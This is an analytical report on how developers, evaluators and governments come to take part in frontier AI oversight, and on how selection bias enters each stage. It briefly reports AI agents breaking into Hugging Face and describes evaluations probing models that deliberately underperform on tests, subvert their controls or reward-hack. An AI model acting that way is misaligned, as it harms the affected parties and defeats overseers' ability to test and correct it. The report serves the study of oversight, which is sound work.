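# Selection effects in third-party oversight of frontier AI: who volunteers, who is chosen and how to design for it

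## What selection effects are and where they enter AI oversight

In third-party oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people outside an AI company check its systems and safety practices. It covers frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An evaluator is any outside organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. Evaluators include nonprofits such as METR, businesses, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Embedded evaluators have staff who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Most of this work happens only because a developer agreed to it, so the developers that agree and the evaluators that get the work may differ from the rest before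 any checking begins.

People disagree about which audits count as "third-party". In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) give the usual definitions. A company runs a first-party audit on its own products, a contractual counterparty such as a customer runs a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" party runs a third-party audit. They add that some people would call a hired consultant's work a third-party audit, while others would deny that it is external oversight at all, because the company pays for it.

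*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why outsiders cannot rely on a developer's publications in place of evaluators. Published material rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some details, such as how a model might help someone build a biological weapon, are dangerous to publish. A company may use its riskiest systems only internally, where the public cannot try them, and a capable model may deliberately underperform in tests. Private access also has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test.

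The developer therefore knows more about its own safety than any outside observer does. Outsiders with little other information will draw conclusions about a company's safety from the fact that it gave evaluators access. Whether those conclusions are correct depends on which companies give access.

### Adverse and advantageous selection

A selection effect is a pre-existing difference between participants and non-participants that influenced who joined or was chosen. Economists have studied these effects most closely in insurance, where the buyer often knows more about the risk than the seller.

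Selection is adverse when the worse risks are more likely to take part. In oversight, the worse risks are the less trustworthy parties. Health insurance, for example, appeals most to people who expect large medical bills. A numerical example in *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011) can be reduced to four customers whom the insurer cannot tell apart. One will cost it 20 on average and the other three will cost 4 each. The average across all four is 8, so an insurer that has to break even charges 8. The three cheaper customers value the cover at only 7.5 each, so they leave and the insurer keeps only the customer who costs 20. They leave even though they value the cover at more than the 4 it would cost to provide.

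Selection is advantageous when lower-risk or more trustworthy parties are more likely to take part. *Propitious Selection in Insurance* (Hemenway, 1992) offers survey evidence that drivers who obtained liability cover were less likely than others to drink and drive. Hemenway attributes this to temperament, arguing that cautious people take precautions and also buy insurance, while risk seekers tend to do neither.

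Theory alone does not settle which pattern holds. Einav and Finkelstein report adverse selection in some insurance markets, advantageous selection in others, and no detectable difference in still others. Selection also depends on a scheme's design. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a review, reports that selection occurs on whichever margin the scheme leaves unpriced. In Australia, Chile and Germany, for example, high-risk people gather in the public pools, where premiums do not depend on individual risk.

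The word "advantageous" is misleading in oversight. If the careful developers volunteer, evaluators spend their time where there is least to find, and the most dangerous company goes unexamined. Brundage and colleagues warn that selective participation could burden responsible developers and leave the public exposed to the industry's least responsible ones. They use "adverse selection" for a different problem, in which careful developers pay for safety while careless rivals make the same claims at lower expense and gain an advantage in selling AI. Here the term refers only to who takes part in oversight.

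### Treatment effects, moral hazard and capture

Selection is easy to confuse with changes that happen after someone has joined. *Advantageous Selection* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, discusses whether to worry about a driver who wears no seat belt. Going without a belt gives a driver a reason to drive more carefully, but people who go without belts are probably more reckless in general. The post concludes that this second effect, the selection effect, is larger.

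In oversight, the change in behaviour that oversight itself causes is the treatment effect. It is a real possibility: Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Suppose, with invented figures, that examined developers average four serious safety failures a year and unexamined ones six. The safer companies seem to have volunteered. Now suppose that, without the examination, the volunteers would have had seven. Then

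observed gap = treatment effect + selection effect

4 − 6 = (4 − 7) + (7 − 6)

Oversight prevented three failures at each volunteer company, but without it those companies would have had one more failure each than the others. Selection was therefore adverse, and the raw comparison doesn't show this because it counts the volunteers' failures only after oversight had reduced them. In practice, nobody can observe the seven failures each volunteer would have had without oversight.

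Moral hazard means behaving worse once covered. A developer with a favourable audit might trim its own safety team, trusting the evaluator to catch mistakes. That would be a harmful treatment effect of the audit. Einav and Finkelstein show that moral hazard also makes insurance claims hard to interpret. Higher claims among the insured may come from adverse selection, moral hazard or both, and equal claims among insured and uninsured people may mean that moral hazard has cancelled out advantageous selection. Lower claims among the insured still suggest advantageous selection, because moral hazard, if present, would have raised their claims.

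This last inference does not carry over to AI oversight. Audits are meant to improve conduct, so they could be the reason volunteers have a good record. But if oversight improves conduct and volunteers still do worse than non-volunteers, they must have started out worse.

An evaluator is captured when it gradually comes to favour the company it examines. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, gives the invented example of an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the developer midway through an evaluation. He shades his findings because he fears that a lukewarm report would lose him both the job and any later invitation. Selection could produce an equally lenient report without anybody changing their mind, if the developer had hired the most lenient evaluator available. Rules on job offers and cooling-off periods address capture, but they do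 little about an evaluator who was lenient from the start.

### Four points where selection can enter

Selection first enters when a developer decides whether to be examined. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists developers' permission among third-party evaluators' requirements, and Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. NPR reported that six large technology companies pledged at the White House in September 2026 to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the pledge was also voluntary. The selection would be bad if the developers with the most to hide stayed away, or if they joined to gain respectability while more careful companies saw no need to join.

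Next, some organisation or government has to act as the overseer. Few people have the skills, and many who do have worked for the developers or share their funders. Bak-Coleman (2026) makes this complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He traces much of their money to charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and notes that the head of one evaluator, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Such ties could cause bias, but they are weak evidence that it has occurred. Former insiders also know where to look and can be harsh critics. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, former OpenAI safety researchers found the company's terms for embedded evaluators unacceptable. Selection would be bad at this point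 if the people and governments that came forward were those with the most to gain from the industry's success or the least able to understand what they were examining.

The developer usually then picks the particular evaluator. Raji and colleagues describe a clear precedent in other fields for auditors being compromised because the company they audit selects, pays or employs them. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, point out that the conflict can persist even with outside auditors if the candidates come from a narrow group. Developers may also have a say over individuals. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A developer has honest reasons to vet people who will see its most valuable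 secrets, but the same power permits evaluator shopping, in which a developer looks for the evaluator or result most favourable to it. When selection goes wrong at this stage, the job goes to whoever is least likely to find or report the worst problem.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar a frontier developer from owning or governing its embedded evaluator, having other significant commercial business with it, or making any payment depend on the findings. These conditions limit which evaluators are eligible but do not specify who chooses among them.

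Selection last enters after the evaluation, when some findings become public and some evaluators get another invitation. If this selection goes badly, only reassuring reports reach the public, and the evaluators who wrote alarming ones are not invited back. When the American government's AI Safety Institute chose the company Scale AI as an evaluator in early 2025, developers could run the tests with Scale and then decide whether to share the results with the institute, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. Newer contracts give developers less discretion but still allow some selection. Under the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI, as thezvi records them, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally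 attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Closing one of these gaps may widen another. In health insurance, selection shifts to whatever the rules leave open. If the same happens in oversight, a law that requires every developer to accept an audit but lets each choose its auditor would end selection at the first point and increase it at the third.

### Less trustworthy in what way, and than whom

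"Trustworthy" covers at least three qualities. An honest developer tells the truth about its systems, even when the truth is embarrassing. A careful one gives up speed or money to avoid harm, and a competent one can make its precautions work. A developer may have one of these qualities without the others. It may be candid about safeguards that do not work, or run an excellent safety team and mislead the public about what the team found. For an evaluator, honesty means reporting what it finds, care means looking thoroughly, and competence means being able to find what is there. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise list an auditor's lack of knowledge or capacity for rigorous testing as a separate risk from its failure to disclose the risks it finds.

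The distinction affects how deep an audit must go. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception. A light audit can catch an honest developer's mistakes, but if dishonest developers are the ones that volunteer, it may certify whatever they choose to show.

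Selection can also favour one quality without favouring others. Einav and Finkelstein describe two insurance markets for older Americans, both with advantageous selection. In long-term care insurance, the evidence suggested that caution was the source, because careful people bought more cover and used nursing homes less. In the market for policies that supplement Medicare, the public health scheme for the elderly, the source may have been cognitive ability. Evidence that volunteers are more competent would therefore be weak evidence that they are more honest.

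The comparison group must be chosen just as carefully. Einav and Finkelstein insist on comparing people who faced the same choices at the same prices, because otherwise a difference may reflect how the insurer sorted its customers. By the same reasoning, a developer that accepted oversight should be compared with one that could have had it on similar terms and declined. A company that nobody offered to examine doesn't belong in the comparison. Evaluators should be compared with others who were able and willing to do the job but did not get it. They shouldn't be compared with a perfect evaluator, because the methods are weak across the whole field. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that evaluations are becoming less accurate as the systems grow more complex. That would be true however fairly the evaluators were chosen.

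The first question is whether developers that accepted a given form of oversight were less honest, careful or competent before it began than those that could have accepted it but declined. The second is whether the evaluators who got a given job were worse in any of these respects than the other evaluators fit for it.

The first step in answering this question is to map who agrees to oversight, who offers to provide it and who does the choosing. We can then use these parties' incentives to predict which way selection should run, and check the prediction against older industries, which have hundreds or thousands of volunteers and non-volunteers. A direct test on frontier developers comes next, but there are only a handful of them, so we should expect only modest evidence from it. The choice of remedies comes last, because a rule that suits one direction of selection can be useless or harmful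 under the other.

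## Mapping how developers and evaluators come to work together

In early 2023 a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities. The team, which became the separate nonprofit METR at the end of that year, worked under a non-disclosure agreement. It had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect either release. OpenAI gave the team access to early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). METR has since described this work as informal pilots or research collaborations, and says it did not audit either model.

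Access widened over the next three years. OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5's autonomy, deception and hacking ability, among other things. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. But developers could still control what evaluators published. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

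In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had six days there over three visits, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.

Two chief executives then promised evaluators much more. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing to bring outside evaluators into AI laboratories, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

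On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor and ensures that someone acts on them.

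This accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It names no auditors, sets no qualifications or independence standards for them, and does not require anyone to publish a report. A company that signed it has therefore agreed to outside evaluation but still makes almost every decision about its form.

### Six things to record

Selection could enter an arrangement through who proposed it, who chose the evaluator, who pays, what access the evaluator gets, who may publish and who decides on renewal. A map of the arrangement should record each of these, along with who could have said no to it.

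Who proposes access matters because a developer that offers it unprompted is more willing than one that agrees under pressure from a regulator, a rival or a scandal. It can be hard to tell whether an offer was unprompted. thezvi writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit evaluators, while ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced it to. OpenAI itself linked the programme to its commitments under the accord, and California had sued the company over safety in the same week. The map should record Altman's pledge, the accord and the lawsuit, because labelling the programme "voluntary" would leave out all three.

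The entry on who chose the evaluator should cover individuals as well as organisations. The entry on payment should include computing time, equipment and the prospect of later work, because an evaluator may value these as much as a fee.

The map should cover access in the most detail. It should list the models, training stages, documents and staff that the evaluator can reach, how long it has, and what happens when it asks for more. For publication, the map should have separate entries for control over conclusions and control over evidence, because a developer that cannot change an evaluator's conclusion may still be able to remove the evidence that would persuade readers of it.

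An evaluator that needs the developer's consent to renew the engagement has a reason to be lenient, even if it is unpaid.

Each evaluator needs its own map, because one developer may give different evaluators very different terms. Each entry should have a date and distinguish what the developer promised from what it has delivered. Mappers should mark unknown terms as unknown, since guesses would reflect their own suspicions.

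### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-level access, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which it calls assessors. The other three are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internal computations.

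| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | Anthropic, in Amodei's September essay | OpenAI, after Anthropic's pledge and the accord |
| Who chose the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies computers and office space | METR and Transluce take no fee; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire |
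| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, records and staff, which differ for each assessor |
| Who may publish | METR, without prior approval but with narrow redactions | The assessors, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Who decides on renewal | Unclear | OpenAI and Transluce intend a second assessment in early 2027; unclear for the others |

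Anthropic's arrangement covers six METR employees. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic encourages its own staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of material from what METR publishes, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may describe the kind of material removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, so readers can tell a report with trivial cuts from one that has lost its main evidence.

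Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers. METR, the only one in the top tier, may publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier may too, but they receive less than METR. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biosafety, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A favourable report from the bottom tier is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

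Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks do not choose their inspectors. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects to the comparison because of scale. He says that large banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure, while six people reading an AI company's internal documents would spend most of their time just keeping up.

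It is too early to know what the new access adds. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had been publishing reviews of this kind since October 2025, so we can learn little about the new arrangement from their publication alone.

### What OpenAI's four assessors agreed to

Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that they will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, or those of their successors. OpenAI expressed the task as four claims for Apollo to test:

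- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out;
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The work has two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised access to selected models (including unreleased ones), versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records and researchers. Apollo plans two public reports.

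OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved therefore cannot discuss their worries with Apollo in confidence.

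OpenAI can also withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because Apollo would often need to see the withheld material to know why OpenAI withheld it.

The rules on redacting evidence and attesting to what employees say have a similar limit. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the findings. In both cases, readers would learn that something is missing but not what it was.

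Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter and narrower job. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing the task properly). They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read selected tests, a large number of transcripts and safety documentation. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

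OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The most important restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It otherwise controls the text of its report, subject to OpenAI's redactions. The board committee will receive the full version, so if the worst problems appear in unreleased models, the committee will know about them but the public will not.

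METR's assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses. OpenAI chose the run and set the limits on access, and METR sets its own priorities within those limits. It may test versions of the model saved during training, and read records of training and of alerts from OpenAI's monitors. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a test of the monitoring itself.

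Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will help OpenAI watch training runs, find faults and improve alignment. They will share their findings mainly with OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI is examining itself with help from a company it considered buying.

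The comparison between the two developers is more informative because both gave METR access. Within about a month, METR got broad access from Anthropic and access to a single training run from OpenAI. METR's own qualities cannot explain that difference, so most of the explanation must lie with the developers. OpenAI was admitting four organisations at once and may have been more cautious about its secrets, so the narrower access doesn't necessarily mean it had more to hide.

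### Whether OpenAI's terms amount to employee-like access

Critics immediately said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that talking to employees matters because it reveals an evaluator's blind spots.

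OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

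This reply defends the programme but doesn't show that it matches the promise. The assessors' criticisms are better evidence because the assessors have an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo had said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

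"Employee-like" is a vague standard, since a company's employees don't all see the same things. METR offered a more precise one in October, saying that an evaluator would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams is close to this. OpenAI's terms fall short of it because they list particular models and records for each assessor.

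The gap became a public dispute in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted Apollo's entire assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, also quotes Chen as disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the assessors have access to OpenAI's largest training run, transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo can ask for more.

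Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI had divided the work into stages, so Chen may have been describing the start of the assessment, while Meinke thought OpenAI had already fixed its full scope. Neither man has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. But the scope greatly affects what Apollo can conclude. From the records of one reinforcement learning run, Apollo might learn whether training rewarded subversion, but it would learn little about whether models attempted it during internal use. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

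Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right has already been useful, because outsiders now know there is a disagreement about scope. Chen's response suggests that using it may also strain the relationship. If OpenAI later declines to renew Apollo's pilot but keeps quieter assessors, that would be a reason to suspect selection at the renewal stage.

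OpenAI does not seem to have picked its assessors for leniency. In September, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident, and Apollo's chief executive testified there about misaligned AI. OpenAI signed agreements with both organisations anyway, and even thezvi, who thinks the terms break Altman's promise, calls the four assessors good picks. However, a developer that controls the scope has less need to control who does the work, because it can admit a demanding evaluator and keep it away from the areas where that evaluator would find the most.

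### Who becomes an evaluator

The field includes both nonprofits and businesses. METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. Goodfire, the large consultancy Accenture, and Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, are businesses.

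A commercial evaluator has a reason to please its customers, but poor work can do as much damage as bias. ITPro traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to "misconfigurations" by Irregular, a commercial firm that tests AI systems. A rule against conflicts of interest would not have prevented this failure of competence.

Several of these evaluators had already worked with the developers that later admitted them. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on training methods meant to prevent scheming, and a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses. A developer has good reason to prefer people who understand its systems and have kept its secrets. But it has also seen how they behave when they find something embarrassing, and can select on that. Newcomers without a record of confidential work find it harder to get in, whatever their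 ability.

Former employees of developers are another source of evaluators, and current employees can determine how well an evaluation goes. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced its assessors in November, Korbak wrote that the promise had been "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

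OpenAI responded that it would deepen access under the evaluator programme over time. NPR's report does not give the company's reasons for the dismissals, so we cannot tell from it whether the three lost their jobs because they supported outside evaluation. Korbak's account is well informed about how OpenAI treats evaluators, but Korbak may have a grievance against the company. The episode still points to a weakness in any arrangement that relies on approved contacts, because the developer can replace the most helpful ones without changing the agreement.

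Philanthropy can free an evaluator from depending on developers' fees. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months for work that includes risk assessments, tests of monitoring systems and incident investigations. It also received support in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding programme. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed pooled funding to extend such support to other evaluators.

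METR depends on developers for access to their models, even when it takes no payment from them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for model use. METR staff have previously argued that developers' reluctance to share access and information limits evaluation more than METR's own lack of capacity does.

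METR lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. No report covers an xAI model, although xAI has given METR access. The list therefore reflects which developers cooperated and which models METR could obtain without a developer's cooperation, and does not rank models by how much they needed examination.

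## Mapping how governments take on oversight and who staffs it

Unlike METR, which depends on developers for access to their models, a government can pass a law requiring developers to allow inspection, as the European Union has done. Britain and the United States have better-known testing bodies, but these still need the developer's consent.

Britain set up its AI institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said its work was rooted in partnerships with companies at the frontier. Developers give the institute models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Fox Business's *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reports that Microsoft announced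 one of these agreements in May 2026.

The British government also wants these companies to help its economy grow. Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic to pursue AI's opportunities, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. A separate unit runs the partnership, but ministers who value it might not welcome a damaging test result.

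The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, which they later renegotiated to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026.

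By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers could see what a model could do for someone who had defeated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the five companies include every major American frontier developer, but this leaves out Meta. The centre had no permanent legal standing because draft legislation to provide it had not passed.

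The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. The European Commission created the office within its own administration in 2024, and the EU's AI Act of the same year lets the Commission enforce rules on general-purpose models through it. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model to determine whether it complies when the provider's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission may demand access to the model through a programming interface or access to its source code, and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules.

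| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it the evaluator | UK government | US government | European Commission and EU legislators |
| Who pays | UK government, roughly $80 million a year | US government, $10 million a year | EU budget |
| Access | Models before release, by agreement | Models before release, by agreement, often with fewer safeguards | General-purpose models offered in the EU, by right |
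| What a developer can refuse | Any test | Any test | Nothing that the Commission lawfully demands, unless it risks a fine |
| Who may publish | The institute, on terms that are unclear | The centre, which has stopped publishing | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| What keeps it going | Developers' consent and, in practice, American approval | Developers' consent and White House support | The AI Act |

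Developers did not choose any of these three bodies, so they cannot look for a lenient one as they might among private evaluators. But in Britain and the United States, they can still decide which models the government tests.

### What developers have refused, and why

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting the UK institute test it, although similar American bodies had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from foreign testers until American authorities had examined them.

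The US government relented in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

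These refusals are poor evidence that either company had something to hide. Six weeks after withholding Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, Anthropic gave METR the broadest access that any outside evaluator is known to have. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A map of a public evaluator should therefore also list any other government that can block its access. Otherwise, we might blame a developer for a decision the US government made.

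Outsiders rarely hear about refusals. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this policy, but it hides whether a developer declined or was never asked.

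American developers can refuse their own government too, but doing so carries risk. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to lower its models' guardrails on autonomous weapons. The day before the May agreements, there were also reports that the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release. A developer under such pressure might sign a voluntary agreement to avoid mandatory review, so its signature is weak evidence of how careful it is.

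In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a second, classified testing process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out. The government asks participating developers to give it a model up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive it.

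The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also found no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The administration finalised its framework for voluntary testing in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what terms developers had accepted or turned down.

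The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models, but a developer can avoid this by not offering a model in Europe, and the AI Act does not make the office's approval a condition of release. The British and American bodies, which test by agreement, may therefore see some models before the AI Office does. The AI Office's advantage is that even the least cooperative developer in the European market cannot simply decline testing.

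### Which states volunteer

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The statement calls for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators given enough access to assess the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

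*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the European Commission among the first supporters of the non-binding statement. Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to the Finnish foreign ministry, cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China or Britain, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

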